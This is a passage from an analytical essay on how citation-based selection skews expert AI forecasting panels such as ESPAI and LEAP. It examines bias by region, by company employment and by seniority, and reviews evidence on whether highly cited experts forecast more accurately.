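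No source here measures what share of alignment research the databases miss. OpenAlex records many preprints, so their authors can receive at least some credit. Forum posts and reports on company websites often have no database record, so citations to them can't be counted.

### Famous names in safety

A defender of citation rankings can reply that many prominent advocates of AI safety rank highly because of their earlier work. Any ranking of AI researchers by citations would include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio, the most cited researcher on Google Scholar, now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks backed by many governments. Silva notes that Hinton told Rolling Stone he considers machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

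It would also include their co-author Yann LeCun, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. All three earned their citations mainly by working out how to train neural networks. The ranking therefore brings people with prominent opinions on both sides of the safety debate onto a panel, but it isn't a guide to who has studied alignment.

The defender can also point out that researchers widely cite safety papers from large laboratories. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) chose four papers from 2017, 2021 and 2022 as canonical for the field, each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. Their first authors are Paul Christiano, Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai and Long Ouyang. Askell, who trained as a philosopher, is an author of three of the four, which shows that someone can become highly cited in alignment within a few years and without a famous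 earlier career. The papers led by Askell and Bai came out as preprints from Anthropic. A citation ranking could find researchers through these preprints, but a survey that invites only recent conference authors would not.

These four papers are a biased test because they were chosen partly for their high citation counts. They also all concern ways of training models on human preferences, which companies adopted to make their chatbots more useful, so people with no interest in safety have reason to cite them. Research on safety cases has no comparable use outside its field. Average citations also vary between large companies. In ETO's data, safety articles by Microsoft authors averaged 99.7 citations and those by IBM authors 45, slightly below the American average of 48.1.

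The reply therefore works well for founders of deep learning and co-authors of widely used training methods, but much less well for someone who has spent five years testing whether models deceive their evaluators and published the results as reports.

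## Which regions do citation rankings leave out?

A researcher's citation total depends on their country as well as their subject. Papers from some countries draw more citations than similar papers from elsewhere, so choosing people from the top of a citation ranking will favour researchers in the more-cited countries.

### Citing at home

Authors cite work from their own country more often than its share of the literature would predict. *A Century of Science* (2017) followed citations between countries over 116 years. In this century, the average country sends about 70 per cent of its citations abroad and receives about the same proportion from abroad. The figure is lower for the seven major scientific countries it examined, and lowest for the United States. In the first quarter of the twentieth century, the same seven countries sent less than 2 per cent of their citations abroad.

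Authors' preference for citing papers from their own country can favour large countries, even if it is equally strong everywhere. Suppose country A publishes 800 papers in a field and country B publishes 200 equally good ones. Each paper lists 45 references, and authors are twice as likely to cite any given paper from their own country as any given foreign one. Each paper from A then cites 40 papers from A and 5 from B, while each paper from B cites 30 from A and 15 from B. On average, papers from A receive 47.5 citations and papers from B receive 35.

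A lead of 36 per cent in citations per paper has a larger effect at the top of a ranking. If a field has 100,000 researchers, a fifth of them in region B, and citations follow a lognormal curve with a spread of 1.3, then region B fills about 21 of the top 200 places. Its proportional share would be 40.

People who doubt China's citation totals often point out that many of the citations come from other Chinese researchers. *Are the contributions of China and Korea upsetting the world system* (2009) argues that correcting for this would require the same correction for other large countries, including the United States.

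Language can widen the gap. A database counts only the citations in works it has indexed, so if it indexes few Chinese or Portuguese journals, it misses many papers in those languages and the citations in them. This probably has little effect on the rankings of leading AI researchers, because the main conferences publish in English. It could have a much larger effect on someone who writes about AI policy for readers in their own country.

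Chinese researchers are also more likely to be affected by the merged database records described earlier. If survey staff discard an implausible record at the top of the list, they may also exclude a real, highly cited researcher whose papers are in it.

### Countries cited more than similar work elsewhere

Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022), in *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, compared how often countries cite each other with how similar their research is. They used nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012 in about 150 fields, and built two networks of countries for each field and year. The first measures how much each country cites every other, and the second measures how similar the abstracts of their papers are. They put both networks on a common scale and subtracted the second from the first. A country is "overcited" if others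 cite it more than the similarity of their work would predict.

Most countries were undercited. The United States was the most overcited country in every group of fields, by so much that the researchers left it out of the average for leading countries. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan were also overcited. Countries mostly kept their positions, with a correlation of 0.66 between their scores in 2000 and 2012.

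Gomez and colleagues also divided countries into a scientific core and a periphery. The core is western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Singapore, China, Japan and South Korea, so India, Brazil and all of Africa fall outside it. In engineering and computational sciences, undercited countries from the periphery made up 40 per cent of all countries in 2000 and 46 per cent in 2012. The number of papers a country publishes explains little of this, since adjusting for it removed only an eighth of the variation between countries.

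An "overcited" country may deserve its citations. Two countries can work on the same subjects while one does better research, and a comparison of abstracts can't show the difference. Gomez and colleagues accept that their measure mixes research quality with national reputation. If the American lead came entirely from better work, a panel organiser would have no reason to correct for it. The experiments on publicity and journals described earlier strengthen the evidence for a reputation effect, because identical or comparable papers received different numbers of citations.

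Grant money can make an early lead in citations last. According to Times Higher Education's report on Nielsen and Andersen's study of the citation elite, highly cited authors are more likely to win grants, which pay for larger laboratories and wider networks of collaborators, and so lead to more papers and citations. Leading American and British institutions still employed the most of these authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of computer scientists is similarly concentrated. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon are among the institutions with the most people on the part of the list drawn from OpenAlex.

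### Why the starting year matters

China's position changed more than that of any other large country. Gomez and colleagues found that China was undercited throughout the 1980s and early 1990s and overcited in the 2000s. By 2012 it had passed some European countries in engineering and computational sciences. Physics World's *Citations in science are biased towards handful of nations* says that China had overtaken western Europe in these fields, but the study claims this only for some European countries.

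The number of Chinese researchers in a ranking can therefore depend on the period it covers. Müller and Bostrom's count covered all years, including the decades when other countries undercited Chinese work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's count starts in 2012, the year Gomez and colleagues' data end. A later starting year also reduces the advantage of long careers, which helps countries whose AI research grew recently.

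Individual researchers may gain less than their country does. A country's many citations can be spread over so many people that few of them rank near the top. Nielsen and Andersen found that between 2000 and 2015 the most cited scientists increasingly lived in western Europe and Australasia and became less concentrated in the United States. AI may have followed a different course, but their study shows that a rise in a country's total citations doesn't automatically put its researchers on a list of 200 names.

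### Where panel members come from

ESPAI surveys recent authors, so its respondents give a rough picture of where active AI researchers come from. The table compares them with the population that the Forecasting Research Institute wanted its panel, LEAP, to represent. The ESPAI figures cover the 1,609 people in the 2023 round who forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and whose region of undergraduate study is known.

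| Region | ESPAI 2023 respondents, by place of first degree | LEAP's target population, by place of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 39% | 14% |
| Europe | 31% | 23% |
| North America | 26% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 4% | 3% |

People educated in Asia probably made up a larger share of the authors invited to ESPAI than of those who responded. They were 39 per cent of respondents, and if they replied at 84 per cent of the overall rate, they were about 46 per cent of those invited.

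The two columns measure different things, so someone who studied in Beijing and now teaches in New Jersey counts under Asia in ESPAI and under North America in LEAP. Such migration must account for part of the difference. LEAP includes economists, company staff and policy specialists as well as computer scientists.

Of LEAP's respondents, 67 per cent lived in North America, and weighting reduced this to 62 per cent. The 60 per cent target matters more than the unweighted panel's seven-point excess over it, because weighting can only bring a panel closer to the population its organisers chose.

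Citation rankings supply only part of that target. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, each of the four expert groups makes up a quarter of the target. The economists include 60 people from the U.S. Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists, and the policy specialists come from research organisations such as Brookings and RAND. The institute later invited speakers from events on the economics of AI. These events had to be in the United States or online, and the speakers don't count towards the target. The industry list is more international, with Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies at the top.

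A largely American panel is easy to defend for many of LEAP's questions, such as what share of American working hours will involve generative AI, how much American electricity AI will use, and how many ride-hailing trips in the United States will be in driverless cars. People who live in the United States know more about its laws, employers and power grids. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which asked five groups about the American economy, recruited only economists who worked in member countries of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that excludes China and India. This seems reasonable for questions about American growth, but it would be harder to justify for a question about when machines will outperform people at every task, or whether people will be able to control them.

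### Do researchers educated in Asia answer differently?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group. Grace and colleagues also found in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023 that people educated in Asia expected it significantly sooner than people educated in North America, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

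Respondents educated in Asia were more pessimistic about AI than others on one question but not on another. When the organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median was 10 per cent among people educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in Europe or North America. Another question asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in every group. On that question, people educated in Asia were more optimistic than those educated in North America. Their median was 15 per cent for "extremely good" outcomes, compared with 10 per cent, and 10 per cent for outcomes that were bad "on balance", compared with 15 per cent.

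A panel with too few people educated in Asia would therefore give later dates. If the combined date moves in proportion to the group's share, the published date of 2047 corresponds to about 2040 for people educated in Asia and 2051 for everyone else. The next table shows the combined date for different mixtures. These dates are approximate because the organisers average whole probability distributions, not dates.

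| Share of respondents educated in Asia | Approximate date for an even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| 46% (estimated share of those invited) | 2046 |
| 39% (actual respondents) | 2047 |
| 14% (LEAP's target share for residents of Asia) | 2050 |
| None | 2051 |

Correcting for the lower response rate moves the date by less than a year, and cutting the group to 14 per cent moves it by almost three years. Both effects are much smaller than the 17-year difference between ESPAI's two ways of asking the question.

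The effect on reported risk is harder to predict. The median answer to most of the extinction questions was 5 per cent, both for the whole sample and for respondents educated in Europe and North America, so those medians would probably stay the same without the Asian respondents. The exception is the question about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the one closest to alignment. Its median was 10 per cent, but only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so losing a few of the more worried ones could push the median below 10.

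### What might explain the gap

Respondents educated in Asia may hold different expectations, and they may also read the questions differently. In defining HLMI, ESPAI asks respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself. Someone reading quickly in a second language could miss one of these qualifications. Small changes in wording move ESPAI's dates by decades, so a misreading more common in one region could produce an 11-year gap.

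People in different regions may also differ in response style, meaning how they use numerical scales. Some people tend to give high numbers whatever the question. This could explain why the regional difference on extinction disappears when respondents have to make five probabilities add up to 100, since they can't give a high number to every outcome.

ESPAI's two question formats for dates allow a better test. A habit of giving high numbers makes HLMI look closer when people give a probability, and further away when they give a number of years. If people educated in Asia gave earlier dates in both formats, the habit couldn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues combined the formats in their published regional comparison, but they released the anonymised data, so other researchers could separate them.

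Two other explanations look weak. Even if people educated in Asia are younger on average, that shouldn't matter much, because time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023. Sympathy with the organisers, whom some researchers associate with AI safety, probably doesn't explain the higher extinction figure either. AI Impacts reasons that people who studied in the United States would be more likely to recognise the organisers than people who studied in Asia, yet the median was higher in Asia.

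The gap could come from where people trained or from where they live now. If it comes from training, LEAP may include more of the Asian perspective than its residence figures suggest, because many AI researchers in North America studied in Asia. If it comes from where people live now, ESPAI's comparison by first degree probably understates the difference between researchers living in the two regions.

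### Reaching researchers abroad

Organisers can list researchers in every region and still fail to reach some of them. ESPAI's staff collected about 21,800 names for the 2023 round and found email addresses for 92 per cent of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses failed, leaving 18,459 working ones, so about 15 per cent of the listed authors never received an invitation. Grace and colleagues don't break this loss down by region, but people who have moved between countries or left a university are especially likely to have an old address on their papers. When the Forecasting Research Institute recruited from highly rated conference papers, it moved on to a paper's next author if it couldn't find contact details for the first. This kept the paper on the list but could replace a hard-to-reach junior researcher with a better-known colleague.

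Paying people is harder across borders too. ESPAI tested payment by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered the money to everyone. But their payment service couldn't send rewards to some participants, and the invitation warned that people in some countries could only direct the money to charity. If payment persuades people to reply, response rates are probably lower in those countries. AI Impacts complains that sending money across many countries and banking systems is a chore. LEAP pays each expert up to $2,000 a year, so a blocked payment would matter more to its members.

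Writing in English is another burden, and it differs greatly between the surveys. ESPAI mainly requires numerical answers. LEAP experts get five or six questions a month and are asked to explain each answer in writing. Their explanations average 92 words, which comes to about 500 words a month. That is much more demanding than giving numbers for someone who reads English papers every day but seldom writes in English without help.

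Political caution is harder to measure. In ESPAI, 73 per cent of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Researchers living under such governments might prefer not to answer, even though the organisers promised to anonymise the results. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it, so few can have skipped the sensitive ones. But caution could still have stopped people from opening the survey or led them to choose safer answers, and neither would show up in a count of skipped questions.

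## How do citation rankings treat researchers at AI companies?

A researcher's employer also affects their citation total. People who wrote famous papers at Google in the 2010s rank very high, but colleagues who build and train today's systems without publishing don't appear.

### Why company papers rank well

About 74 per cent of the 217 people on CSET's lists of leading American AI researchers held university posts while they were publishing. But company staff made up a larger share of the list by citations than of the lists by number of papers or by h-index.

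Company researchers probably write fewer papers than academics and get more citations for each. For example, an engineer with ten papers cited 5,000 times each would have 50,000 citations, while a professor with 300 papers cited 100 times each would have 30,000. The professor would still rank higher by number of papers and by h-index. The professor's h-index would be 100, and the engineer's would be ten because an h-index can't exceed the number of papers.

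Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, compared papers instead of people. They took AI papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph, which OpenAlex set out to continue, and looked up the authors' employers in a register of organisations. They sorted the papers into those written only at universities, only at companies, or jointly. After dropping patents, preprints and anything from before 2012, they had about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 joint papers, with data up to mid-2021. They repeated the comparison for five leading AI conferences and, as a check, for electrical engineering.

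| Who wrote the paper | Mean citations, all AI journals and conferences | Mean, five AI conferences | Median, five AI conferences | Mean, electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 17.2 | 24.3 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Companies only | 83.6 | 80.1 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Both | 70 | 37.6 | 8 | 9.9 |

In the first column, companies wrote or co-wrote about 7 per cent of the papers, and those papers received about 24 per cent of the citations. In electrical engineering, papers written only at companies have no such citation advantage.

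At the five conferences, the typical company paper had the same number of citations as the typical university paper. A few very famous papers produced the gap in the averages. Those papers matter most for a panel drawn from the top of a ranking.

Google wrote about one in seven of the company papers and received most of the citations. Without Google, the company average falls from 83.6 to 41.3 citations per paper, and without the three leading companies it falls to 24.3, not far above the university average. The 2018 Google paper that introduced the language model BERT had more than 15,000 citations, about an eighth of the total for all 1,500 company papers.

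Part of the advantage comes from subject matter. Companies concentrated on computer vision, machine learning and language processing, which draw many citations whoever writes the papers. But Färber and Tampakis describe an earlier analysis of around 90,000 AI preprints in which company papers kept their lead after the researchers adjusted for topic, year and number of institutions. Hiring probably contributes too, since another study they review found that researchers with more citations were more likely to move from universities to companies. Publicity may also help. Company papers received more than twice as much online attention as university papers on average, although the median was the same.

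In 2012 the three groups received almost the same number of citations per paper, and the gap opened the following year. A ranking that starts in 2012 therefore covers the years when Google's papers did best, and it includes the researchers who wrote them, wherever they work now. It is less informative about the companies that lead the field today. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten most cited companies in the data. Because OpenAI began as a non-profit, the comparison may have excluded its papers, and Anthropic started only in 2021.

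### People without a citation record

The Forecasting Research Institute found citation data for 95 per cent of the computer scientists who answered its LEAP survey, but for 59 per cent of the respondents from industry. No citation ranking could have included the other 41 per cent, however low its cut-off. The institute reached them because it also looked for people by job.

Some of the people missing from citation rankings are engineers who help train large models. They keep thousands of processors running, prepare the data and find out why a training run has failed. They may understand the limits of current systems very well but have no reason to write a paper. Other people missing from the rankings do research that their employer keeps private, or have published too recently to have been cited much.

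Long author lists cause a different problem. Suppose 200 people write a technical report that draws 10,000 citations. Under the usual counting method, each of them receives all 10,000, well above LEAP's threshold of 1,000 for some recommended people. The person who designed the training method gets the same credit as someone who checked a table. If the organisers divide the credit equally, everyone receives 50 and nobody passes. If they invite only first authors, they reach one person in 200.

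### Are companies publishing less?

Companies published a growing amount of AI research until 2021. Several studies that Färber and Tampakis review found that companies' presence at the main AI conferences grew during the 2010s, even as companies published less in other sciences.

The evidence since then is mostly about companies' motives for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training details secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. In 12 interviews, participants suggested that companies would keep such systems to themselves to protect their lead over competitors. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four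 expected public release and six gave a mixed answer. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown.

These expectations cover only models. A company that holds back a model to avoid helping its rivals has the same reason to hold back a paper explaining how the model works, but neither source counts company papers after 2021. Companies may still publish a lot about safety, applications and older methods while saying little about how they train their best systems. A simple count of papers would miss that change in what they publish.

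Any decline would take years to affect a citation ranking, because old papers keep earning citations. Someone who wrote a famous paper in 2017 and has published nothing since 2022 can still rise in the ranking every year, while a talented person who joined the same company in 2023 may never enter it. The ranking would still include company staff, but increasingly people who were well known before the secrecy began.

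### Invited, but not answering

Finding company staff by job only partly solves the problem, because many of them don't take part. Staff of the leading AI companies were 18 per cent of the people the Forecasting Research Institute invited to LEAP but 8 per cent of those who responded, so they joined at about 40 per cent of the rate of everyone else. Eight per cent of a panel of 339 is about 27 people. Even if they were a random sample of company staff, an estimate of the share holding some opinion would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

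This is non-response bias rather than coverage error, because these people were on the institute's list. Their reasons for not responding are hard to confirm, but LEAP takes a lot of time and pays little compared with salaries at these companies. Employers may also discourage staff from discussing future models with outsiders. If so, respondents may be disproportionately people whose work isn't secret, and their forecasts could resemble those of well-informed academics. Giving those forecasts more weight wouldn't add the knowledge of those who didn't respond.

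### How differently do company staff think?

Field and colleagues found that most company researchers thought steady improvement would lead to AI systems able to do AI research. Academics were more likely to see fundamental obstacles, and more sceptical that such systems would set off explosive growth, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

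The researchers interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, including seven current employees of the leading AI companies, four former employees and nine academics. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The sample is far too small to measure how common any opinion is, and only one person developed the categories for the answers. The researchers also used Claude, a model made by one of the companies involved, to sort participants' positions.

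The selection method probably understates the division. Many of the academics had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops related to it, and professors who think the subject is silly would seldom have been included. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

Employer and region are also hard to separate. A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money, and several European participants described similar scepticism at home. The views of company staff in these interviews may therefore be specific to Silicon Valley. Staff at a car maker or a Chinese technology firm might agree with the academics.

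Anthropic's survey of its own staff is much larger but uses a different comparison group. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026.

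The 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries is between company staff and American adults, most of whom aren't AI researchers, so it can't show how staff differ from other experts. Academic specialists might fall anywhere between the two figures. Staff and the public also do different jobs, and Anthropic's staff include many programmers, whose work suits current AI well. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff and 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Anyone with that experience might reasonably expect more from AI over the next few years.

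According to the Korean summary, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for American growth in 2030 was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public, both far above normal growth. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. Replacing academics with company staff could therefore greatly change a panel's economic forecasts through one assumption about how much time AI saves.

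### What only insiders can see

Company staff may expect faster progress because they have seen evidence that other people haven't. In Field and colleagues' interviews, a former company researcher said that much of the difference came from watching sceptical arguments fail, one after another, inside the laboratory. The public can seldom check such claims, but in late 2026 an outside organisation was able to look closely.

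METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on how it trains its models, the computing power it uses, and the test scores of unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing some of the research.

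Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

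Anthropic's own publications showed a similar gap a few months earlier. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. The public statement was accurate, but a forecaster who read it could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

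Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Few outsiders follow the subject more closely than METR's team and Greenblatt, so if they underestimated the pace, a panel of highly cited professors probably would have too. Mowshowitz adds that company staff had been saying publicly for some time that progress was accelerating, so outsiders could have learned a good deal by believing them.

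Inside information can still mislead. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Insiders can also be poor judges of their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

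Forecasting panels can use some private information without exposing it. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's scores can raise a probability from 40 to 70 per cent and reveal almost nothing about the model. But LEAP also asks experts to explain their answers, and the employee would have to leave out the real reason or give a weaker one. Other panellists and readers might then reasonably discount a confident forecast because the argument for it looks weak. Confidentiality rules can therefore make insiders less useful to a panel even after they agree to take part.

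### Interests, believers and dissent

Company staff might also expect fast progress for reasons unrelated to evidence. Many own shares in their employer, and those shares gain value if investors expect powerful AI soon. Sceptical participants in the interviews pointed out that companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too, so their opinion is not a neutral baseline for measuring company bias. One academic said that colleagues who raise the subject of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and a company researcher thought that academics feared losing their funding.

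Selection could produce a large gap between company and university researchers without any bias or secret knowledge. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers expect very fast progress, and a company hires 30 people, 24 of them from that group. Now 80 per cent of its staff expect fast progress, compared with 9 per cent of the 70 researchers who stayed in universities, though nobody has changed their mind. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that strong believers often leave academia for the leading companies, so some of the gap must come from this sorting.

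A survey could separate these explanations by asking people for forecasts when they join a company and again two years later. If their views change much more than those of similar people who stayed in universities, working there affects their forecasts, whether through evidence or pressure. Former employees offer a partial test because they no longer depend on the company, though they may still own its shares. The four interviewed held mixed views, but they are too few to settle the question.

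Financial interest is a less convincing explanation for company staff's views on the dangers of AI. Staff protecting the value of their shares would be expected to predict rapid progress and play down the risks, since fear of AI invites regulation. In the interviews, however, company researchers tended to take both the progress and the risk seriously, and the people who showed little concern about AI systems doing AI research were largely academics.

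In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many people whose income depends on building AI fast were asking for the means to slow it down. Their views of the danger differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, mentioned a "possible need" for coordination.

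The statement is weaker evidence that staff think independently of their employers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so many employees were agreeing with their own leaders. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown, and an international arrangement would also bind competitors. They shared the premise that AI might soon automate much of AI research, a claim that divides company staff from academics. The list of signatories names hundreds of company employees whom a citation ranking might miss, but a survey sample drawn from it would leave out everyone who read the statement and disagreed.

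## Do highly cited researchers forecast better?

A panel chosen by citation ranking has a larger share of senior people, Americans and staff of a few famous institutions than the field does. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast could ignore this if people above the cut-off forecast better than those below it. Researchers have tested this idea, or something close to it, in economics, the life sciences, nuclear safety and politics.

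### Economists predicting an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran the most direct test in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 versions of the instructions that offered different motives to work hard, such as higher pay or a comparison with other workers. The two economists showed academics the average score for three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 314 academics they contacted, mostly from conferences on behavioural economics, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

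In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the least cited third of the academics made the most accurate forecasts. Overall, academics with more Google Scholar citations made larger errors, and the link was statistically significant until the analysis controlled for academic rank and field. The evidence that highly cited researchers forecast worse is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that they don't forecast better, because other marks of seniority gave the same result. Associate and full professors did worse than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics.

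Knowing the subject did not help either. Some academics had published on the motive that a particular version used, such as giving to charity. The results rule out a reduction in their error of more than about 8 points, compared with an average error of 169.

Rushing probably doesn't explain how highly cited academics performed on the survey. They did not seem to answer faster or less carefully than others, and academics who spent longer were not more accurate.

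DellaVigna and Pope also asked the academics which of their colleagues would forecast best, and the academics expected the highly cited ones to be significantly more accurate. Organisers who recruit from a citation ranking to get better forecasts make the same assumption.

Performance on a small forecasting test predicted accuracy better than a CV did. Academics whose forecast for one simple pay-based version of the experiment was 100 points closer to the truth were about 9 points closer on the other versions. Among students and online workers, the same difference corresponded to forecasts that were 30 points closer.

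The academics were all well qualified, so the experiment can't show that expertise is useless. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors on average, but ranked the 15 versions as well as the academics did. The subject was also far from AI, and predicting how hard people will work for a small bonus may take different skills from predicting when a machine will reach a milestone.

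### Reputation in the life sciences

Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops, each too small to detect a modest link between reputation and accuracy. Weighting the six results by group size gives an overall correlation of about −0.18 between a person's reputation and the size of their errors. The standard error is about 0.10, so the correlation may be due to chance. If it is real, better-regarded people are slightly more accurate, and reputation explains about 3 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

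A citation ranking would probably predict accuracy no better than reputation did. Reputation in the workshops correlated significantly with years of experience in all six groups, but with number of publications in only two. Burgman and colleagues conclude that publication records are an unreliable guide to accuracy, although their tables compare accuracy only with reputation, not directly with publications.

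### Weighting nuclear experts by citations

In the 1990s, the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked panels of experts how radioactive material would spread after an accident at a power plant, and what harm it would do. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang used seven of these panels in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes* to test whether highly cited experts forecast better. Each panel had four to eight members, who had also answered 8 to 55 questions whose answers the researchers could check.

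They combined each panel's answers in three ways. The first weighted all experts equally. The second weighted each expert by the number of papers by other panel members that cited them, excluding self-citations. The third, performance weighting, was based on the experts' accuracy on the checkable questions.

Each combination's score in the table is its calibration multiplied by its information, and higher is better. Calibration is the probability that a forecaster whose ranges were statistically correct would miss by this much by chance, so a value near zero means that the stated ranges don't fit the facts. Information measures how narrow the ranges are.

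| Panel | Experts | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 7 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 6 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Fallout in rain | 7 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Dry fallout | 8 | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
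| Spread through the air | 8 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.38 |

Cooke and colleagues report that citation weights beat equal weights in four of seven panels. Citation weights also scored slightly higher on soil and plants, but every method failed there. Performance weights won every time, though the comparison favors them because the same questions were used to set the weights and grade the results.

This is the best evidence in favour of citations, but it supports only a mild use of them. A ranking with a cut-off removes people altogether. Cooke and colleagues tried this on four panels by dropping everyone no colleague had cited. When they gave the remaining experts equal weight, calibration fell in two panels, stayed the same in one and rose in one. They concluded that their data do not support using citations to nominate experts.

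Citations can be an erratic guide to who will score best. On the health effects panel, the only one of the seven members whom no colleague had cited had the best score. On the panel about the spread of material through the air, the expert with about 65 per cent of the citation weight had the best score, more than double the next. An organiser could not have told from citations alone which panel's citations would predict the best score.

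These counts also differ from the ones AI surveys use. A citation from another member of a small panel comes from a specialist in the same subject, while a Google Scholar total also includes citations from people who used a researcher's dataset or software and have no opinion about the researcher's judgement.

### Fame and political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute, spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The programme reports more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000. Tetlock usually asked for the probabilities of three possible outcomes, so counting each probability separately would explain most of the difference.

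According to CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), Tetlock found that fame was the only trait that consistently separated better forecasters from worse ones, and that the more famous experts did worse. In *Why pundits get things wrong*, Tetlock instead says that thinking style distinguished accurate forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain everything through one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who weigh evidence from many places.

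The two accounts fit together if the media prefer hedgehogs. Tetlock's data suggest they do, since experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident and received less attention. He told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants to be in the media. He also thinks overconfident people seek out attention.

That explanation doesn't apply well to citations. A television producer may book a guest because of a bold prediction, but a researcher who cites a paper on training neural networks rarely cares what its author expects to happen by 2040. Tetlock's result applies better to panel members whom organisers choose for their public influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, includes 12 people from TIME's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

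### AI forecasts that have come due

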